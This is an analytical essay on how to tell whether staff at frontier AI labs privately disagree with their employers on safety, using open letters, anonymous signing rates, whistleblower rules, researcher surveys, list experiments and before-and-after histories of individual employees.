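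These researchers sometimes get their way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported on the episode using internal messages. Staff also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

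Curi's account of staff influence on regulation comes partly from the staff themselves, so how much credit they deserve is uncertain. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies. Sources close to the labs told Curi that executives were also responding to political hostility and safety incidents, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable.

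After Jacob Coxon resigned, several people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. This is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can say that AI is extremely dangerous. But the company's leaders say much the same, so saying this is probably less risky for staff than saying that those leaders are handling the danger badly.

Leverage also mainly helps people who are hard to replace. A recruiter or a junior engineer has much less of it, so public argument among famous researchers is weak evidence of whether everyone else feels free to join in. The October dismissals also suggest, as Curi notes, that OpenAI's tolerance has limits.

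### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies specifically. According to Transformer, it defines employees more narrowly than a bill the governor vetoed the year before, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects. The law could help someone who reports a serious hidden danger, but it probably does little for someone who thinks their employer's strategy is a mistake, and much of the disagreement at labs is of that kind.

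The labs also have their own policies to protect staff who raise concerns, but these make staff less afraid to speak up only if staff trust them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report concerns anonymously, including credible safety concerns that didn't involve a breach of any specific policy. But it set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving reports. According to Transformer, sending reports through OpenAI's legal team also creates a conflict of interest, because that team would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

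### What chilling predicts

AIWI selected 30 cases of insiders speaking anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026, and classed 16 of them as concerning AI safety. It had documented only six named whistleblowers over nearly a decade, and concluded that anonymous reporting was now far more common.

However, the count is weak evidence of chilling. AIWI chose its cases from a larger set, and the labs have grown and attracted much more press attention since the earliest named cases. AIWI also defines safety concerns broadly enough to include delays to OpenAI's data-centre project. In another case, the sources were people who knew about the US government's use of xAI's Grok model to monitor federal workers, not lab staff. None of the 16 cases concerns Google DeepMind, which could mean that its staff are content, more discreet or less interesting to reporters.

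A better test would compare answers given with and without a name. Suppose a lab asks 1,000 employees whether its safety work is adequate. Management sees every answer, but sees names on only half, chosen at random. If 30% of the anonymous group say the work is inadequate, compared with 10% of the named group, fear of being identified probably explains most of the 20-point gap. People who think speaking up is futile, or who prefer to argue internally, should be about equally common in both groups.

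If fear causes the gap, better protection should shrink it. Suppose the lab signs a binding promise that critics will keep their shares. If, a year later, 22% of the named group call the safety work inadequate and the anonymous figure is still 30%, the promise has probably made people more willing to speak. If the gap closes because the anonymous figure falls to 10%, it is more likely that people have changed their minds or dissenters have left. An unexplained dismissal should lower the named figure and leave the anonymous one roughly unchanged.

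Finding no gap between anonymous and named answers would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that everyone is happy to speak or that nobody trusts the survey. Staff who suspect that the company can trace their answers will be just as careful in an anonymous survey as in a named one, and anyone at OpenAI who has heard about the leak-tracing tool has some reason to suspect this.

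## What do staff letters show about hidden disagreement?

An open letter that staff can sign by name or anonymously is the closest public equivalent to a survey with named and anonymous answers. The anonymous signatures reveal views that people hold but won't put their names to. Unlike a survey of all staff, however, a letter covers only the people who choose to sign it.

The table compares four letters that lab staff have signed since 2023. The costs of signing are rough judgements.

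| Letter | Who could sign | Signers | Anonymous signers | Likely cost of signing | Employer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, on Sam Altman's dismissal | OpenAI staff | 738 of about 770 | None reported | Low, and refusing was probably riskier | The board opposed it, but Altman stood to gain |
| June 2024, on a right to warn | Current and former lab staff | 13 | 6 | High for current OpenAI staff | OpenAI welcomed debate but did not endorse the demands |
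| February 2026, on military AI | Current Google and OpenAI staff | Over 450 early on, later nearly 900 | About half of the first 450 | Moderate | Altman had stated the same limits |
| July 2026, on pacing AI | Staff of frontier labs | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 | 24% on the first day | Low at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

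OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday evening, 738 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him, according to *Wired*'s report *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. He returned to the company within days.

Many signers probably meant what they signed. The letter criticized how the board had dismissed Altman, and the board had not clearly explained its reasons. An employee could sincerely object to that without admiring Altman or having any view on AI safety. One forum commenter, who works in finance, imagined the staff wondering how the board would treat them if it treated the chief executive this way.

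Staff also had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called that sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone on the same pay, but only verbally. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, summarises a *Business Insider* report in which current and former staff called the threat to move there a bluff. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive, but millions of dollars were at stake.

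Some staff told *Business Insider* that they had felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused, also reported feeling pressure. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter contained no demand for an independent replacement. OpenAI dismissed him the following April, officially for leaking information. He says the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis.

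Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *OpenAI #8* that if OpenAI retaliated against everyone who refused, many people probably signed to protect themselves, and the 95% figure becomes meaningless. Staff who signed in November could not have known what would happen to Aschenbrenner in April, but they could see that Altman might soon be their boss again, at OpenAI or at Microsoft, and that the few people who hadn't signed would be easy to identify. Another commenter compared the letter to the Anticharter, which people in communist Czechoslovakia signed for fear of losing their jobs. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because rival companies were eager to hire OpenAI's staff, as Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*.

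Self-selection fits too, since Altman has said that he approved every hire himself.

Each signature also gave the remaining staff another reason to sign, because if most of the company left, the shares of anyone who stayed would be worth very little. Suppose 300 people signed out of conviction, another 250 signed once they saw those 300 names, and 188 more signed once they saw 550. The total would be 738, the same as if all 738 had been convinced from the start. Knowing when each person signed would help a little in distinguishing these cases, although some people may have signed late only because they had been asleep.

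The most surprising signature was that of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, whom many people blamed for organising Altman's dismissal. As Fortune pointed out, by signing he was calling for his own removal from the board. He said he regretted his part in the board's actions, and left the company six months later. His signature adds as much to the total as that of Altman's most devoted supporter.

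The letter shows that nearly everyone at OpenAI preferred signing to not signing that weekend, but it can't show how many of them would have supported it in a secret ballot.

### Thirteen signers and a right to warn

Seven months later, a much smaller group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to allow criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not punish people who disclosed confidential information after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 signers from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, some of them former staff.

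All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two of the seven who had left. The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear" retaliation. The only current lab employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, and had signed partly to make clear that the demands were not just about OpenAI.

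The four anonymous signatures show that at least four OpenAI employees supported these demands but did not want to give their names. The true number could be far higher. Asking the wrong colleague to sign could have exposed the organisers, so they probably approached only people they trusted. The letter about Altman, in contrast, reached almost the whole company in a weekend, so comparing its 738 signatures with these four would greatly exaggerate how united the staff were.

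Some people who were worried about AI opposed the letter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought public discussion of the risks was critically important, but called it "obviously crazy" to let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He said lab leaders had long supported staff who talked openly about the dangers. Two years later he signed the statement on pacing AI under his own name. His missing signature in 2024 didn't mean that he wasn't worried.

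### Google and OpenAI staff on military AI

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures. Engadget soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and said that about half of the signers had withheld their names.

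According to Engadget, all the signers were verified as current employees, and the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Without verification, outsiders could sign anonymously, or one employee could sign many times. But to be verified, signers presumably had to show somebody proof of where they worked. Staff who feared this information might leak had a good reason not to sign even anonymously, so the list probably leaves out some of the most frightened staff.

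OpenAI's staff were not clearly opposing their employer when they signed. Altman told them in a memo that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Then, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. An employee who had signed to support the company's position could now look like a critic of the company without having changed their mind.

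Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. By then the letter had nearly 900 signatures. Fear didn't stop everyone from speaking out, though someone as senior as Dean risks less than most.

### A statement the labs endorsed

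*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, four of its other co-founders, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief AI scientist, so for many staff, signing meant agreeing with their company's leaders.

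A copy of the list posted on GitHub, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison reports 1,324 signers by early August. The table breaks down the first-day list.

| Company | Signers | Anonymous signers | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

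At Anthropic, 128 people withheld their names from a statement that their chief executive had signed, so fear of the company seems an unlikely reason for most of them. They may have disliked the publicity, expected abuse online, or worried about what a future employer or the government would think. Anonymity is therefore a poor measure of whether staff are afraid to disagree with their employer, unless there is something to compare it with.

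This statement can provide a rough baseline. If about a fifth of signers stay anonymous even when their employer approves, a much higher share on a riskier letter is more plausibly due to fear. At OpenAI, the anonymous share was four out of four in June 2024 and 18% in July 2026. Four people are a tiny sample, and OpenAI changed its exit agreements between the two dates, but the share was higher on the riskier letter, as expected.

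The difference is smaller for Google. Even if every OpenAI employee among the first 450 signers of the military letter was anonymous, more than 40% of the Google signers must have been too, compared with 35% for the July statement. Google's staff might have been more reluctant than OpenAI's to give their names on the July statement because Google was not one of the two companies that endorsed it. But Meta didn't endorse it either, and its share of anonymous signers was the same as OpenAI's, although that figure is imprecise because Meta had only 62 signers.

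Signers' comments are another place to look for hidden views. If people were keeping their strongest criticism anonymous, the anonymous comments should be harsher than the named ones, but they aren't. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote under her own name that building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google was worried about contributing, through the company, to a race that made catastrophe more likely. The comment from an anonymous Anthropic employee, who was terrified by how unprepared society was, is no stronger. However, only five of the 70 comments on the first day were anonymous, perhaps because a distinctive comment can reveal who wrote it.

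Signers also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noted. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jacob Coxon also signed, weeks before he resigned from Anthropic with a far stronger warning.

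Mild wording made this range possible. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the statement for saying about as much as it could without losing signatures. It also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, who complained that the statement was "softpedaling" and that phrases like "may need" were there to attract signatories. Both are describing the same trade-off, since a stronger statement would have had fewer signers but revealed more about what each one believed.

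### How many staff signed?

On the first evening, Andrew Trask calculated what share of each company's staff had signed. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures:

- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567, or 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
- Google and Google DeepMind: 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

The signature counts are roughly right. Trask got them by searching the page for each company's name, which counts an entry such as "Google DeepMind, Google" twice. Even so, the counts are close to the totals in akrolsmir's copy.

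The staff numbers are much less reliable because they come from LinkedIn. Profile counts can include contractors and people who have left, and they miss staff who have no profile. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. If it has doubled every year since, as leogao's rough description suggests, it would have had about 4,900 by July 2026, less than half the LinkedIn figure. That would put its share at about 7%. This estimate is also very rough, but the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic could be much smaller than Trask's figures suggest. If LinkedIn also overstates Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's true share is above 9.8% and the gap is wider than this estimate implies.

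Google's percentage divides signers from across Google, including a security chief from its cloud business, by 10,219, which Mowshowitz takes to be the number of people at Google DeepMind. Counting only Google DeepMind's signers would lower the share, and dividing by all of Google's staff would make it tiny. But if Google DeepMind has about 6,000 employees and most of the signers work there, its share would be close to the 3.3% that Trask calculated for OpenAI. The figures show that most staff at all three companies did not sign on the first day and that Anthropic's staff probably signed at the highest rate, but they are too imprecise to show how much higher it was.

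### What does a missing signature mean?

Even accurate signing rates would not show how many staff agreed with the statement. Employees sign only if they agree with it, see it in time, and are willing to act. Suppose half the staff agree at each of two labs. At the first, 60% of those who agree see the statement in time and a third of those sign, so 10% of all staff sign. At the second, 40% of those who agree see it in time and a sixth of those sign, so 3.3% of all staff sign. The first lab's signing rate is three times the second's, even though the same share of staff agree at both.

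People who don't sign a staff letter may disagree with it, have no opinion, be afraid to sign, or not have heard about it. Others may like the general idea but object to one sentence, as Aschenbrenner did in 2023 and Achiam did in 2024. Some probably meant to sign later, since the July statement gained 190 signatures in its first few days.

If Anthropic's rate is higher, self-selection is an obvious explanation, because the company's culture interview appears to favour people who worry about AI. Approval from the company's leaders is another. The month before, Anthropic had published research that pointed to the need for the same tools, so its staff were repeating company policy. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, so company endorsement alone can't explain the gap. But an employee might respond more to seeing the chief executive's name on the list than to reading a corporate post. The organisers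 may also have known more people at Anthropic.

### How a letter can correct a false impression

Pluralistic ignorance can keep people quiet even when most of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 staff privately think it is moving too fast, but each believes only about 100 others agree. Each would speak up if they knew at least 250 colleagues agreed. Nobody speaks, so all 600 go on believing they are in a small minority.

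A letter with 300 verified signatures would show the worried staff that they are wrong about how many colleagues agree with them. It would work even if all 300 signers were anonymous, because the staff need to know how many people agree, not who they are. All 600 would then have a reason to speak.

Privately telling each employee the same number would be less effective. Each would learn that 300 colleagues agreed, but not whether those colleagues knew it too, and might still hesitate to go first. A public list removes this doubt because everyone can see it and can see that others see it. This makes the information "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

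Several signers gave this as a reason for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the July statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that people at labs in the United States and China would see that the others also wanted to slow down, and wrote, "that's when coordination becomes possible". David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon, and thought showing broad agreement was a valuable step.

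The organisers of the military letter had a similar aim. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and said this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, their stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

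A letter can also make pluralistic ignorance worse. If only 80 people at the imaginary lab had signed, the other worried staff would probably have taken it as confirmation that few colleagues agreed with them. Someone at Anthropic who reads that 9.8% of staff signed could conclude that the other 90% are unconcerned. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting signatures privately and promising to publish them only if they reach a certain number. People who are afraid of standing out can then sign knowing that their names will be published only alongside many others.

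It isn't clear how far any of these letters corrected a mistaken belief among staff. Nanda was glad to see a consensus across the labs, but he may not have been surprised by it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, became more optimistic about the future largely because of the July statement, and Mowshowitz took it as evidence that support was stronger than people had thought. Both are outsiders, though, and staff may have known all along what their colleagues believed.

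Even if staff at every lab knew that all the others wanted to slow down, each lab would still have a reason to keep racing, because it could expect to lose customers and researchers if it slowed down alone. The July signers acknowledged this, which is why they asked for a way to slow everyone down together.

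## What can surveys separate, and what have they found?

Unlike a staff letter, a survey can count people who disagree or have no opinion, as long as they answer. The largest surveys of AI researchers compare those in industry with those in academia, and there have been a few smaller attempts to reach staff at frontier labs.

### Industry and academia

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew listed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences and emailed nearly 8,000 of them. Between August and October 2024, it received answers from 1,013 experts living in the United States, a response rate of 12%. Of the respondents, 66% worked at universities and 21% at private companies. The table shows some of their answers.

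| View | University experts | Company experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 |
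| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 |
| Think AI designers take White adults' views into account at least somewhat well | 74% | 73% | 1 |

With roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points between the groups. The gap in confidence in companies is much larger. Even so, nearly two in five company experts told Pew that they had little or no confidence in companies.

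University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The team also sorted by hand 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk was named in 3.4% of them, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

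The question asked for "one thing", so someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might still name misinformation because it is already happening. The team also put answers about keeping AI under control into a separate category, which got 4%. Adding that category and the ones for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would raise the total to at most 12%.

AI Impacts instead asked researchers for a probability and got a very different result. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan et al. object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and leave no room for other concerns.

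That complaint is fair, but a question about people's greatest worry doesn't record their second and third worries, so the 3% and the 40% could both be accurate for the same people.

Both surveys of industry and academia are also more than two years old, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That overall share can't show whether people at labs differ from people elsewhere.

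### Reading a gap, or the lack of one

Selection, persuasion, motivated belief and silence could each explain Pew's 21-point gap, just as they could explain agreement at a lab. University researchers compete with companies for staff and computing power, so their own interests could also explain part of the gap.

A gap can also arise because the groups differ in other ways, such as their share of men. Pew found that 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. If men made up 90% of the company experts and 70% of the university experts, and where people worked made no difference to their views, about 60% of the company experts would be positive, compared with 55% of the university experts. That would account for five of the eight points in the table.

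The lack of a gap on one question is weak evidence about other questions. In the London survey, company researchers named existential risk about as often as academics did, but they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). The two groups gave similar answers on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, with 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics in favour.

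Even on a single question, equal shares can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose 3% of researchers start out mainly worried about existential risk, but most of them avoid industry, so only 1% of the people who join companies feel this way. If another 2% of those who join come to feel this way because of what they see at work, industry ends up at 3%, the same as academia, and comparing the two reveals neither the selection nor the persuasion.

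### Industry and frontier labs

Pew's conferences included one on AI in finance and another on language technology in healthcare, so its "company experts" may work for banks or medical software firms. If 20 of the 210 or so worked at frontier labs, all 20 could have lacked confidence in companies and the overall figure would still be 39%, as long as 33% of the other company experts lacked confidence too. The figure would also be 39% if none of the 20 lacked confidence and 43% of the others did.

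The question was also about US companies in general. An Anthropic employee could have little confidence in them and plenty in Anthropic, which may be why the employee works there. The London survey could reach only people who had posted papers, and many lab staff never publish, including most of those in sales, security or policy.

People's specialism may affect their views on AI risk more than their sector does. Field surveyed 111 experts and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged only 1.57. The survey included fewer than 20 people from industry and about ten safety researchers at most, many of them from one fellowship programme, so the exact averages mean little. Still, staff at a lab with a large safety team could seem more worried than staff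 at a university just because more of them work on safety. Comparing safety researchers at labs with safety researchers elsewhere would be fairer.

### Asking lab staff

Gladstone AI made an early attempt to collect the private views of lab staff for a report on AI risks that it wrote for the US State Department. The company spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of the concerns they raised. One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another doubted that their lab could contain artificial general intelligence, even though it expected to build such a system soon. According to Gladstone's report, many technical staff also privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a skilled attacker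 from stealing models.

Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they did. This supports the idea that some staff keep quiet to protect their influence as well as their pay.

Like Mills's conversations with alarmed employees, the interviews can't show how common such views were. Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and people without concerns had little reason to use it. The interviews are more useful for choosing questions for a proper survey.

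The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of staff at six companies, mentioned earlier, covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Answers about what stops people could help to distinguish fear from a belief that speaking up is futile. Most other evidence doesn't separate the two.

To protect respondents, AIWI promises not to record their IP addresses, advises them to use a personal device and a private network, and makes every question optional, including the one about where they work. It stores any contact details separately from the answers. The ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

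Anonymity makes it harder to check whether respondents work at a lab. AIWI controls where it shares the survey, asks about details that only insiders should know, and looks for contradictory answers. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but elsewhere on the same page it promises to collect no metadata. There may be an innocent explanation, but lab staff are likely to notice the contradiction. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the survey page gave no results as of June 2026.

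### Who answered?

A survey percentage means little unless we know how respondents came to take part. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. The figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency.

Suppose 10,000 people work in AI and 3,000 of them (30%) have kept quiet in this way. A survey invites all of them. People who have kept quiet are more interested in the subject, so 20% of them answer, compared with 2% of everyone else. That produces 600 answers from people who kept quiet and 140 from people who did not, so 81% of respondents report having kept quiet.

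A reader would need to know who counted as an AI worker, how the agency found them, how many it invited and how many worked at a lab before applying the agency's figure to frontier labs. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once didn't challenge an inflated accuracy figure in a meeting would count among the 82%.

The same caution applies to the better surveys, by Pew and University College London. About nine in ten of the people they tried to reach did not take part, and may have different views from those who did.

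### Counting views that people won't admit

Staff who do answer may not tell the truth. A list experiment gets around this by never asking anyone directly whether they hold the sensitive view.

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 400 lab employees into two groups of 200. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee this morning" and "I dislike flying". Each person reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. The average is 1.8. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "I think this company is moving too fast to be safe". Its average is 2.2.

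Because the researcher formed the groups at random, the four harmless statements should add about 1.8 to the second group's average as well. The other 0.4 comes from the fifth statement. Each person who agrees with it adds one to their count, so an average increase of 0.4 means about 40% of staff agree. Nobody can tell whether someone who answered "three" agrees with the fifth statement, even if their name is on the form.

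Suppose the researcher also asks a third random group directly, with names attached, and 15% say the company is moving too fast. The difference of 25 points is an estimate of how many people hide the view. Those who answered "no" were falsifying their preferences, while those who skipped the question were only withholding them.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, meaning a typical person's count is about one away from the average. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1, and the margin of error is about twice that. The estimate is 40%, give or take 20 points. Even if the 15% were exact, the hidden share could be anything from 5 to 45 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 3,100 people in each group, more staff than Anthropic's LinkedIn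 headcount in July.

The researcher should also choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. If all four are true of someone in the second group who agrees with the fifth, that person has to answer "five", which reveals their view. At a lab, the statements should also be things the employer can't look up. A company that knows who has a doctorate and who used to work at Google could subtract those from the count. Some nervous employees may report a lower number to be safe, in which case the true share is higher than the estimate.

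### When stated and sincere support move apart

Another method compares survey answers from before and after an unexpected event that makes honesty riskier. In September 2006, the Chinese authorities dismissed Chen Liangyu, the Communist Party's chief in Shanghai, and accused him of corruption. Chen had been popular in the city, and foreign media mostly described the dismissal as part of a power struggle. A national survey happened to be under way, and it interviewed 119 people in Shanghai before the news broke and 281 afterwards.

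In *Lying or Believing?*, Jiang and Yang (2016) compared two kinds of question. Some openly tested loyalty, such as whether following the government can never be wrong. Others, such as how happy people were and whether courts always side with the government in major cases, seemed harmless but were likely to reflect their views of the dismissal. A separate online test with 311 people confirmed that the first kind felt more sensitive. To account for nationwide changes, the researchers compared how answers shifted in Shanghai with how they shifted in other provinces.

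After the dismissal, stated support in Shanghai rose by roughly a third of a standard deviation, while actual support, which the researchers estimated from the harmless questions, fell by 0.5–0.6 standard deviations. People whose answers to the harmless questions were unusually negative tended to express unusually strong loyalty, but only after the dismissal. Stated support was also higher when the interviewer was older, again only after the dismissal, perhaps because people were more likely to mistake an older interviewer for an official.

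The method's weak point is its measure of actual support, because someone could be sad to lose a popular local leader and still sincerely trust the national government. The method also shows that many people's stated and sincere views moved in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how many people lied. A list experiment estimates that number.

Jiang and Yang found the most falsification among groups such as wealthy people, the highly educated, frequent internet users and public employees. They suggest that people falsify most when they have access to other information and are vulnerable to punishment. Lab staff have plenty of information and often a lot of equity to lose, although a lab can't punish its critics as severely as the Chinese state can.

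A lab that polled its staff every week could use the same method. After an event like the October dismissals at OpenAI, it could check whether more people said they trusted the leadership while fewer said they would recommend the company to a friend. Comparing these answers with those of staff at other labs in the same weeks would show how much of the change came from the general news.

### Why one survey is not enough

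A perfect list experiment would reveal the hidden disagreement at Cedar, the third invented lab, but it could not distinguish Alder from Birch. At both labs 88% of staff privately agree, although only Birch persuaded many of its staff. Asking staff what they believed before they joined would help only if they remembered accurately, and people may recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

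Surveying the same people from the date they are hired would tell the two labs apart. Bauman and Rose did something similar with students' donations. Suppose 200 people accept jobs at a lab, and 120 of them (60%) agree with the lab before they start, compared with 50% of a comparison group outside it. Two years later, 160 of the recruits are still there. Of those 160, 104 (65%) agreed at the start and 128 (80%) agree now. Agreement in the comparison group has risen to 55%.

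The lab is now 25 points above the comparison group. Hiring contributed 10 of those points and departures 5. Staff who changed their minds added 15, but probably 5 of those would have been added anyway, since opinion outside the lab rose by the same amount. The remaining 10 points are the effect of working at the lab, although the survey can't show whether evidence or motive produced them.

Following individuals would also show whether the rise from 104 to 128 means that 24 people came to agree, or that 34 did and 10 stopped agreeing. The second case would suggest that something people see at the lab persuades some of them and dissuades others.

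A survey needs to keep following people after they leave. In this example, 16 of the 40 leavers had agreed with the lab when they joined. If 10 of those 16 came to disagree and left because of it, a survey of current staff would miss them, and the lab would look more persuasive than it is.

Following people over time requires linking their answers, which makes them easier to identify. An outside organisation could hold the key that links the answers, or respondents could create a code that only they know. List experiments offer more protection, and a researcher could run one when people join and another two years later. But with 160 remaining recruits split into two groups of 80, the margin of error would be about 31 points. To measure an effect of 10 points this way, researchers would have to pool thousands of recruits from several labs, and the result would describe the labs on average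 rather than any one of them.

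## What do the same people say before, during and after a lab job?

Nobody has published a survey that follows recruits through a frontier lab, but a few people have written enough for outsiders to trace their views over time. These individual histories can't show how common a pattern is, but they can show the order of events, which a survey of current staff can't. If someone held a view a year before starting the job, the job didn't cause it.

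Suppose the question is whether a lab does more good than harm. The table shows four possible histories.

| Before joining | During the job | After leaving | Likeliest explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the lab | Agrees | Agrees | Self-selection | The lab's published arguments persuaded them before they applied |
| Disagrees | Comes to agree | Still agrees | Persuasion by evidence | They still own shares, or dislike admitting a mistake |
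| Either | Privately doubts, says nothing in public | Criticises the lab | Chilling | Confidentiality, or a preference for arguing internally |
| Either | Sincerely agrees | Comes to disagree | The job had shaped their beliefs | They learned something new after leaving |

Outsiders can't distinguish an employee who hid their doubts from one who had none until they left, because both say nothing critical in public for years and then publish an essay. They would need something written during the job, such as a diary, an internal memo or a message to a friend.

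### A record from before the first day

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic, he published an unusually detailed account of his beliefs. His new job was to help design Claude's "constitution", the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, but was less sure than he would have liked. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic.

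He worried that the job might make him say less in public, so he agreed terms with Anthropic in advance. He needs its approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but can otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also worried that the job might change what he believed. He planned to keep talking to people with varied views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something that justified the change.

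In 2026, Carlsmith returned to some of the same questions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, now as an Anthropic employee speaking for himself. He still thought a wiser and better coordinated world would delay superintelligence, probably by several years. He wanted the law to bar companies from taking meaningful risks with everyone's lives unless a neutral third party had certified that they met clear safety standards. He still rejected the idea that people worried about AI should work only on slowing it down. These views are close to what he wrote before he joined.

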